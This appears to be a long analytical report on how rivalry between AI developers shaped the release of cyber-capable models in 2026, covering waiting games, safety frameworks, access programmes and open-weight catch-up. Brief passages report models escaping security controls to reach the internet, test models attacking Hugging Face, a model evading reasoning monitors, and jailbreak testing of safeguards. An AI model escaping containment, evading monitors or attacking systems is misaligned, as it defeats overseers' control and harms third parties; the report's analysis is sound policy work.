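This is at least as good as a single gain of 4 if *q* is a quarter or more. Two companies that can see each other's releases and respond quickly may therefore be able to wait even when *g* is 4. They still have to trust each other to start, and they have to agree that more waiting is useful.

The value of waiting probably falls over time, since defenders can deal with the most dangerous flaws first. If *b* starts at 8 and falls by 0.5 a week, and *c* is 2, the two companies together would do best to wait 12 weeks, until *b* equals *c*. Under competition, with a date fixed in advance, they can keep waiting only until *b* falls to *c* + *g*. That takes 10 weeks if *g* is 1 and 4 weeks if *g* is 4, so competition in this version shortens the head start but does not remove it.

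If two companies differ in how long they are willing to wait, the less patient one sets the limit for both. A company willing to wait 10 weeks will wait only 4 if that is its rival's limit. Each additional rival makes it more likely that at least one will be impatient.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days on its own. The difference is only suggestive evidence that competition shortens the wait, because the wait applies to research inside the company and not to sales. Amodei also called the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

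### What the weeks are worth to a real developer

Nobody outside the companies can measure *b*, *c* and *g*, but Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering and the events around it give some idea of what affects them.

The gain from going first, *g*, is likely to be largest when models are similar and customers can switch easily. Constantin reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. There is also some evidence that customers notice when a developer falls behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' models. Revenue still rose by 45% in three months, and others attributed the slower growth to the time of year.

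The cost of waiting, *c*, depends on how much a developer must pay while it is not selling. Anthropic's income varies with customers' use of its models, but many of its computing costs are fixed. It warned investors that slower-than-expected growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds at $131 billion. A company with that much money can survive a few weeks without a new product, but the commitments still give it a strong reason to keep growing.

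A restricted release can reduce *c* if the chosen defenders pay for access, and can also reduce pressure from the customers who want the model most. But if those customers get early access, their competitors without it have a reason to look for another supplier.

Liability affects both *b* and *g*. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. A developer that releases first is the easiest to blame, because for a time attackers cannot get the same ability from anyone else. Once several developers sell equally capable models, it is harder to show which one an attacker used. Liability would therefore discourage early release most if courts could trace an attack to a model and hold its developer responsible, and would make little difference if they could do neither.

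Anthropic also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit. A public disaster involving its model would hurt its reputation, but an extra month of patching earns little credit because the public doesn't see the attacks it prevents.

Customers who are also targets should value the head start. A bank that buys an AI model also runs software that an attacker with the same model might break into. If several large customers asked developers to wait, and moved their business away from any that did not, *b* would rise and *g* would fall. But each bank benefits from the head start whichever developer it uses, so it can support waiting in principle and still buy from the company that releases first.

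Investors could shorten or lengthen the time a developer is willing to wait. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Before a share offering, a company wants to show investors fast growth, which discourages waiting, but it also wants to avoid an embarrassing incident, which waiting could help prevent.

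Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and had paused general release of new frontier models while it improved its safeguards. He called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The shares nevertheless rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports.

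Investors did not treat this delay as a disaster, but one morning's price is weak evidence that they reward restraint in general. The same announcement included proposals for rules that would slow rivals too, and rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors also judge a delay differently if they expect the company to keep its lead. They might react worse to a delay by a rival with weaker finances or an older model.

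### Can developers compete to be careful?

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others copy it because they want the same staff, customers and favourable press. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking candidates who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

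In the two-developer example, a reward for being careful reduces *g*. If enough customers and engineers avoided a company that released recklessly, *g* could become negative, and the company that released first would lose by doing so.

Some practices have spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in 2023, and similar frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic also committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and an accord between the White House and AI companies then advocated similar steps, Amodei writes. On the day of Anthropic's November announcement, OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards in an essay of their own, according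 to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. That incident gave the company its own reason to slow down, so the delay is not good evidence that the company was copying a rival.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said that some parts of its plan to influence others had worked "but others have not", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

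Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company can influence others more if it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, covers an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin emphasizes this problem. Calvin cites Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up research and its retreat from promises to stop. Amodei replied by listing choices that had hurt the company, including the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices hurt Anthropic but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

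Both lists can be accurate. A company may accept large costs for safety and still race, particularly if it believes it must lead to have influence. The race to the top therefore seems more likely to spread testing, publication and outside review than long delays. A rival can copy the first three while continuing to release models, and outsiders can see that it has done so. A company that copies a 12-week wait gives up 12 weeks of sales, mostly to benefit people who will never know about it.

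### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they intend to do before they train or release a dangerous model. Some clauses in these frameworks depend on what other developers do. Such a clause could allow a developer to drop a precaution when a rival does, or it could be an offer to hold back if others will.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.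 In a later document on legal requirements, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. A developer that keeps waiting after a rival has released an equally capable model gives up the benefits of release but protects few people. The clause may also discourage a rival from going first, because in the two-developer example a company gains much less by releasing early if the other will follow within a week.

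Still, the clause mainly gives OpenAI a way to relax its requirements. It sets conditions for lowering them but contains no promise to raise them or to wait longer if rivals do. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass once another dangerous model is on sale, because a second one adds less risk. If every developer stays only slightly above the least careful one, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them. The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful safeguard, because it lets outsiders dispute OpenAI's account of what the rival did.

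Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI describes. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic could revise the policy, and it replaced the commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

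The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors.

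| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
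| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in the race model, where a team uses its lead to work on safety. The second is a real offer to hold back if others do. But none of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in the most likely situation in a close race, where it has near rivals and at least one of them lacks strong protections. The second commitment's condition covers all competitors, so a single one without strong protections releases Anthropic from it.

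Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough, and admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, and the policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. Anthropic may therefore choose to wait, but a rival can't rely on it to do so.

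The commitments also cover less than defenders might hope. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model by its ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so a model could be excellent at writing exploits and still fall outside the first two commitments.

It is unclear whether those commitments now apply. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Even if it will soon have a highly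 capable model, it would not have to delay unless it also had the required evidence about its competitors.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its security measures to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. This could encourage others to adopt them, but Google did not specify how many had to do so or what it would then be obliged to do. Semafor reports that the heads of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

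If a developer replaces a firm promise with a conditional one, rivals may also be less willing to believe its next promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, includes the argument that Anthropic was right to abandon its original, unworkable commitment, but that people should still hold a company accountable for breaking its word. In the two-developer example with *g* at 1, a record of rewritten promises could lower a developer's confidence in its rival below the 60% it needs to wait.

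If two developers each promise strong protections once they have strong evidence of the other's, neither has to act first, and both can end up waiting. They would need to adopt the protections together, or let someone they both trust check what each has done. Outside evaluators with access to several developers could provide some of the evidence about each developer's protections. The developers would also need to say in advance which findings would mean they have to wait, and for how long.

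## Did rivalry change how AI developers released cyber-capable models in 2026?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing passages of text, but at first released only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two graduate students had published their own model of the same size, and critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention.

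Seven years later, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to release models that could find and exploit software flaws. The table lists their main decisions in 2026.

| Date | Decision | Who could use the strongest cyber abilities | What the rival had just done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, with no general release | About 50 chosen organisations | Opened identity-checked access in February |
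| 14 April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | Announced Mythos Preview |
| About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards | Verified defenders, who meet fewer refusals | Kept Mythos Preview restricted |
| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Kept Mythos Preview restricted |
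| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations | Launched Daybreak, a security programme |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners | Glasswing partners | Had GPT-5.5 on general sale |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | OpenAI and selected testers | Had Fable 5 on general sale |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to partners | Vetted partners | Delayed Astra |
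| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to everyone, with safeguards | A small group of testers | Released its 5.1 models |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access to applicants | Approved security teams | Had Astra on general sale |

### A similar model goes on sale after 16 days

In April, Anthropic set no date for a general release of Mythos-class models. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then, so their head start began before the public announcement. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and invited other AI companies to help set industry standards.

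A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It also expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks users' identities and relaxes some safeguards for those who pass, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents this as preparation for more capable models due within months. Constellation Research acknowledged in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) that "Anthropic envy" was a possible explanation, but thought a safer way of releasing dangerous models was emerging. OpenAI had started the programme in February, two months before Glasswing, so it did not take the idea of vetted access from Anthropic's announcement, though the announcement may have led it to expand the programme sooner.

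OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone around 23 April, with its standard safeguards. Outside tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview had been public for only about 16 days.

OpenAI did restrict who could use that ability freely. From 7 May, selected defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on their own systems. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the company intended this version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Ordinary customers therefore had a model with much the same underlying skill, but with safeguards against using it for attacks. How far this shortened the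 defenders' head start depended on how easily attackers could get around those safeguards.

On 11 May OpenAI launched Daybreak, combining its models, its code-scanning tool Codex Security and a network of partners. The partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. All three were also launch partners in Glasswing. A security company that works with both developers can compare their models and terms, and has less reason to wait if one refuses it access.

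Google was both a competitor and a partner. It joined Glasswing as a launch partner, and participants could buy Mythos Preview through its cloud business, among other channels. Amazon and Microsoft had the same two roles. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were not among the named launch partners. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attributed any decision in the table to a launch by Google, Meta or xAI, although Anthropic's warnings about similar models covered the whole field.

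### Anthropic's nine weeks

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed such safeguards. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, though GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview in some tests.

One week later Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to everyone, describing its safeguards as robust enough for general release. Only Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models off general sale for nine weeks after announcing them, three weeks less than the best head start in the simplest version of Landolt and colleagues' game. However, the partners had started early and still had exclusive use of the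 unrestricted version.

The change between 2 and 9 June followed weeks of work, though it looks abrupt. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic must therefore have been close to a decision when it wrote that strong safeguards did not yet exist.

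It also chose a method it could introduce quickly. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to the weaker model.

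The safeguards were strong but had not stopped every line of attack. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. However, the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad. Competition could explain the hurry, but so could the company's stated aim of bringing advanced AI to as many users as possible.

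A shortage of computers may also have mattered. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, while Fable 5 cost $10. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. A company that cannot serve an expensive model to everyone loses less by restricting it. Anthropic did not give capacity as a reason for the April restriction, so its influence on that decision is a guess, but the company may have lost little by restricting the model for part of the nine weeks.

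On 12 June a US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. On 27 June Anthropic learned it could restore Mythos 5 to a defined set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, Cyber Security News reports. Both models were fully available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

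On 22 June, during the suspension, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and announced more partnerships in seven countries and the European Union, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). But it did not release the permissive model to the public while its main competitor was absent.

### OpenAI's delay of Astra

In July, OpenAI models under test carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To strengthen its security, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next model, Astra.

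On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra. Its Preparedness Framework gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

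Three days later OpenAI released a different security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to vetted users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model without some of its outer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them the specialised one. In an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the specialised model completed 95% of the requests and the general model under Daybreak Blue completed 2%. OpenAI could therefore delay Astra and still offer its security customers a new model, which reduced the commercial cost of waiting.

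OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, and confirmed Astra's own Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The full delay is unknown because OpenAI has not published the original release date. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks" because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and extra time spent on safety.

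The company used some of that time to improve its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also less likely to ignore security restrictions, but it was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the systems that read its written reasoning. OpenAI released the model while it was still investigating that weakness.

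Anthropic had released new models two days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale and Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners. tbreak adds that Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to certain US organisations. OpenAI likewise gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers. Neither company responded to the other's launch by selling an unrestricted version to everyone.

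### Invitations and identity checks

Anthropic invited organisations to join Glasswing, adding about 150 in June. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Choosing members this way gives the model to organisations where a single fix protects the most users, and a small group is easier to supervise.

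The developer then has to decide whose defence matters most. Glasswing's first members were all US-based, according to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A small company without contacts at Anthropic was unlikely to gain access by lobbying, even if its software was important.

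OpenAI argued in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's programme accepts applications and that individuals can prove their identity with a photo of a government document. A security researcher in New Zealand could therefore apply without an invitation.

An identity check shows who an applicant is, but not what they will do with the model or whether someone will steal their account. If each approved account had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the source of an attack in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack would be about 2.5% with 50 accounts and about 92% with 5,000. Wide access therefore depends heavily on detecting misuse quickly. OpenAI required phishing-resistant logins for individual users of its most permissive models from June and hardware security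 keys for individual Daybreak accounts from September.

The calculation understates the risk of invitations, because one invited organisation may give the model to hundreds of employees. It also leaves out the benefit of more defenders. If the 5,000 users find and fix flaws that the 50 would have missed, wider access can be worth the extra risk.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes became more alike over the year. OpenAI gave its most permissive models to small groups first and declined to name the organisations testing Astra's advanced abilities. Anthropic mentioned a future Cyber Verification Program in its April announcement. In October it opened three tiers of the expanded programme to applicants and moved Glasswing members into one of them. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu found Anthropic's verification programme similar to OpenAI's after applying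 to both.

In August both companies also began to offer defenders the results of a model's work through other companies' security products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced its version on 10 August, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) followed on 21 August. In Anthropic's version, a hospital might receive a suggested patch or a security alert but could not give Mythos instructions, so a criminal who became a customer could not ask the model for an exploit. This arrangement lets the developer reach many more defenders, but it is less useful to a researcher whose investigation does not fit the product.

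### Was the warning about Mythos marketing?

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. On 30 April Altman confirmed that OpenAI would also restrict access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*.

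The restriction brought Anthropic attention and eager customers, and the usage credits Anthropic gave to partners introduced large companies to a product they might later pay for. But the company also gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance over earlier models, so Anthropic's warning was true even though it also helped promote the model.

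A better argument for Altman's side is that GPT-5.5 had nearly the same abilities and OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for general release. If OpenAI was right, Anthropic could perhaps have sold Mythos sooner. Anthropic argued that no developer's safeguards were good enough yet, and that a similar model without adequate safeguards would make attacks much cheaper and easier for almost anyone. The companies therefore disagreed more about how well a developer could control the models' use than about what the models could do.

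That disagreement narrowed over the summer. In April OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its next, more powerful models, but by August it was delaying Astra to build stronger safeguards. Anthropic, meanwhile, had found a form of general release that it considered safe enough. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the argument because, according to Forlini, it sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

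### What drove the timing?

If OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to match each other, a launch by one should have made the other release sooner or accept weaker safeguards. Several launches came close together, but this is weak evidence of a race because both companies made announcements so often. OpenAI made at least ten announcements about its cyber-capable models and programmes between 7 April and 3 September. If these had fallen on random days, the chance of at least one in the week after any given Anthropic launch would still have been about 38%.

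Astra's release two days after Anthropic's 5.1 models is especially hard to interpret as a reaction to them, because OpenAI had already spent several weeks strengthening and testing its safeguards. OpenAI may still have known or guessed that Anthropic was about to launch.

Competition is a more plausible influence on the release of Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for nearly seven weeks by then, and Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards to get the model out quickly. Prices also fell. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens by November, less than a third of the original price of Mythos Preview. Cheaper computing could explain some of the drop, but a developer with no rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

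The developers may also have copied each other's caution. OpenAI limited its most permissive models to selected defenders soon after Glasswing began. Anthropic's June release used the same arrangement OpenAI already had for GPT-5.5, with safeguards for the public and fewer restrictions for approved defenders. By October, Anthropic was also taking applications for access.

Yet two companies with the same problem can reach the same solution independently. Anyone who wants to sell a cyber-capable model while keeping its abilities from attackers will probably think of blocking dangerous requests and making exceptions for defenders. By 7 April, both companies had plans for vetting users. Copying better explains how quickly each expanded its programme than why they chose the same basic design.

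Government pressure clearly caused Anthropic's withdrawal in June. Lawfare reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By contrast, no known order required OpenAI to delay Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. However, officials had briefed companies that week on a new framework for testing models before release, so OpenAI may have had a political reason to appear careful.

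The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's own framework explain that delay better than rivalry does. OpenAI first paused training because of the incident, then imposed the controls that its framework required for a model that might be Critical. It did this while Fable 5 was on general sale, and it did not invoke the clause that lets it relax its requirements when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards may have left OpenAI no grounds to invoke that clause, in which case Anthropic's caution made it harder for OpenAI to justify being less careful.

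Competition could still have affected when OpenAI ended the delay. A company might begin a pause because of an accident and end it early because a rival is about to launch. OpenAI's decision to release Astra with a known weakness in monitoring is consistent with this. But OpenAI might have accepted that weakness even without a competitor, since the model did better in most of its other safety tests.

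The companies' internal plans would help to separate these explanations. An investigator could compare the planned release date and required safety tests for Astra in June, in August after the incident, and just before Anthropic's September launch. If OpenAI brought the date forward after learning of a rival's plans, or dropped a test to meet the earlier date, that would be evidence of a race. If OpenAI had fixed the tests in advance and released Astra as soon as it passed them, Anthropic's launch probably made little difference.

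Evidence of copying might include emails or meeting notes in which staff propose a safeguard because a competitor had introduced it, or because customers had asked for the same protection. These records would be especially convincing if the company had previously rejected the idea as too expensive. Outside evaluators working at both companies could collect them without showing one developer's plans to the other.

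The suspension of Anthropic's models from 12 June to 1 July also offers a natural test, because OpenAI did not control when it began or ended. If OpenAI postponed launches or added safety tests during the suspension, and reversed those changes in July, competition had probably been pressuring it. But a company might also speed up to win customers while a rival is absent. OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June doesn't show how it responded to the suspension, since it may have planned the update long before.

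### Stronger models kept inside the companies

By November the debate had moved to unreleased models. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, because these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause general releases of new frontier models.

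Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but the reason for holding these models back is different. If a developer keeps a model in-house because it can't reliably control the model, outside defenders get a head start only if they can use the model or are told about the flaws it finds.

A developer that keeps a model internal also gives up less than the lost sales suggest, because its staff can still use the model to write code and help build the next one. The company can therefore stop launching products without slowing its research. Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

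## How soon do other developers catch up?

A head start ends once attackers can get an equally capable model from another developer, so it can last only until the least restrained developer able to build one catches up. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI took 16 days to start selling a close match. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, took four to five months to publish a model that came close in some tests and that anyone can download.

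Those intervals run from one public launch to the next, but outsiders don't know when each company first had the ability in-house. The best public evidence comes from two government bodies that test models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equally good?

AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for both models on two more tests.

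| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks | Solve short, separate problems that normally need an expert | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI network attack | Take over a simulated company network | 3 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into exploits | 57.2% | 40.7% |

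The first three gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Two equally good models that each complete a quarter of network attacks on average would still get different totals in about four out of five such comparisons. On the expert tasks, the two models are 2.8 points apart, which is less than the difference between AISI's two results for Mythos Preview (the earlier result, cited by Mosk, was 73%). CAISI's puzzle scores each have a standard error of almost 3 points.

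Mythos Preview was clearly better on ExploitBench, where the gap is more than ten times its standard error. Each model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, together with the patch that fixes it. It earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how powerful its exploit is, from causing a crash to running any command the attacker chooses. It doesn't have to find the flaw or move through a network. All 41 flaws are in V8, so a high score depends on deep knowledge of one program, while the other tests cover a wider range of work.

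Lack of access to Mythos Preview would have hindered a group that builds browser exploits more than a criminal trying to break into a poorly defended company. But CAISI switched off the developers' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability for these scores, so ordinary OpenAI customers could not use all of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic stayed close on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, Axios reports. AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of models getting better at programming and more autonomous, according to The Decoder. If so, a rival will probably catch up by improving its general model, without copying a secret technique or even trying to make the model better at hacking.

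### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Anthropic and OpenAI run their leading models on computers they control. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so people can run and modify the model themselves. The most capable of these open-weight models come from China.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models in 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, though AISI puts less trust in this result because it comes from fewer tests. From the two results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

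Other estimates differ, partly because some cover more than cyber skills.

| Open-weight model | Released in 2026 | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 3 to 6 months (DeepSeek); 5 on short cyber tasks (AISI); about 8 across five fields (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 4 to 7 months (AISI); about 4 (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | August | About 4 months (CAISI); 6 to 7 (Epoch AI) |

CAISI treats models like students who have sat different exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

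*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks up when the leading US models had the same ability. On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93% of the time.

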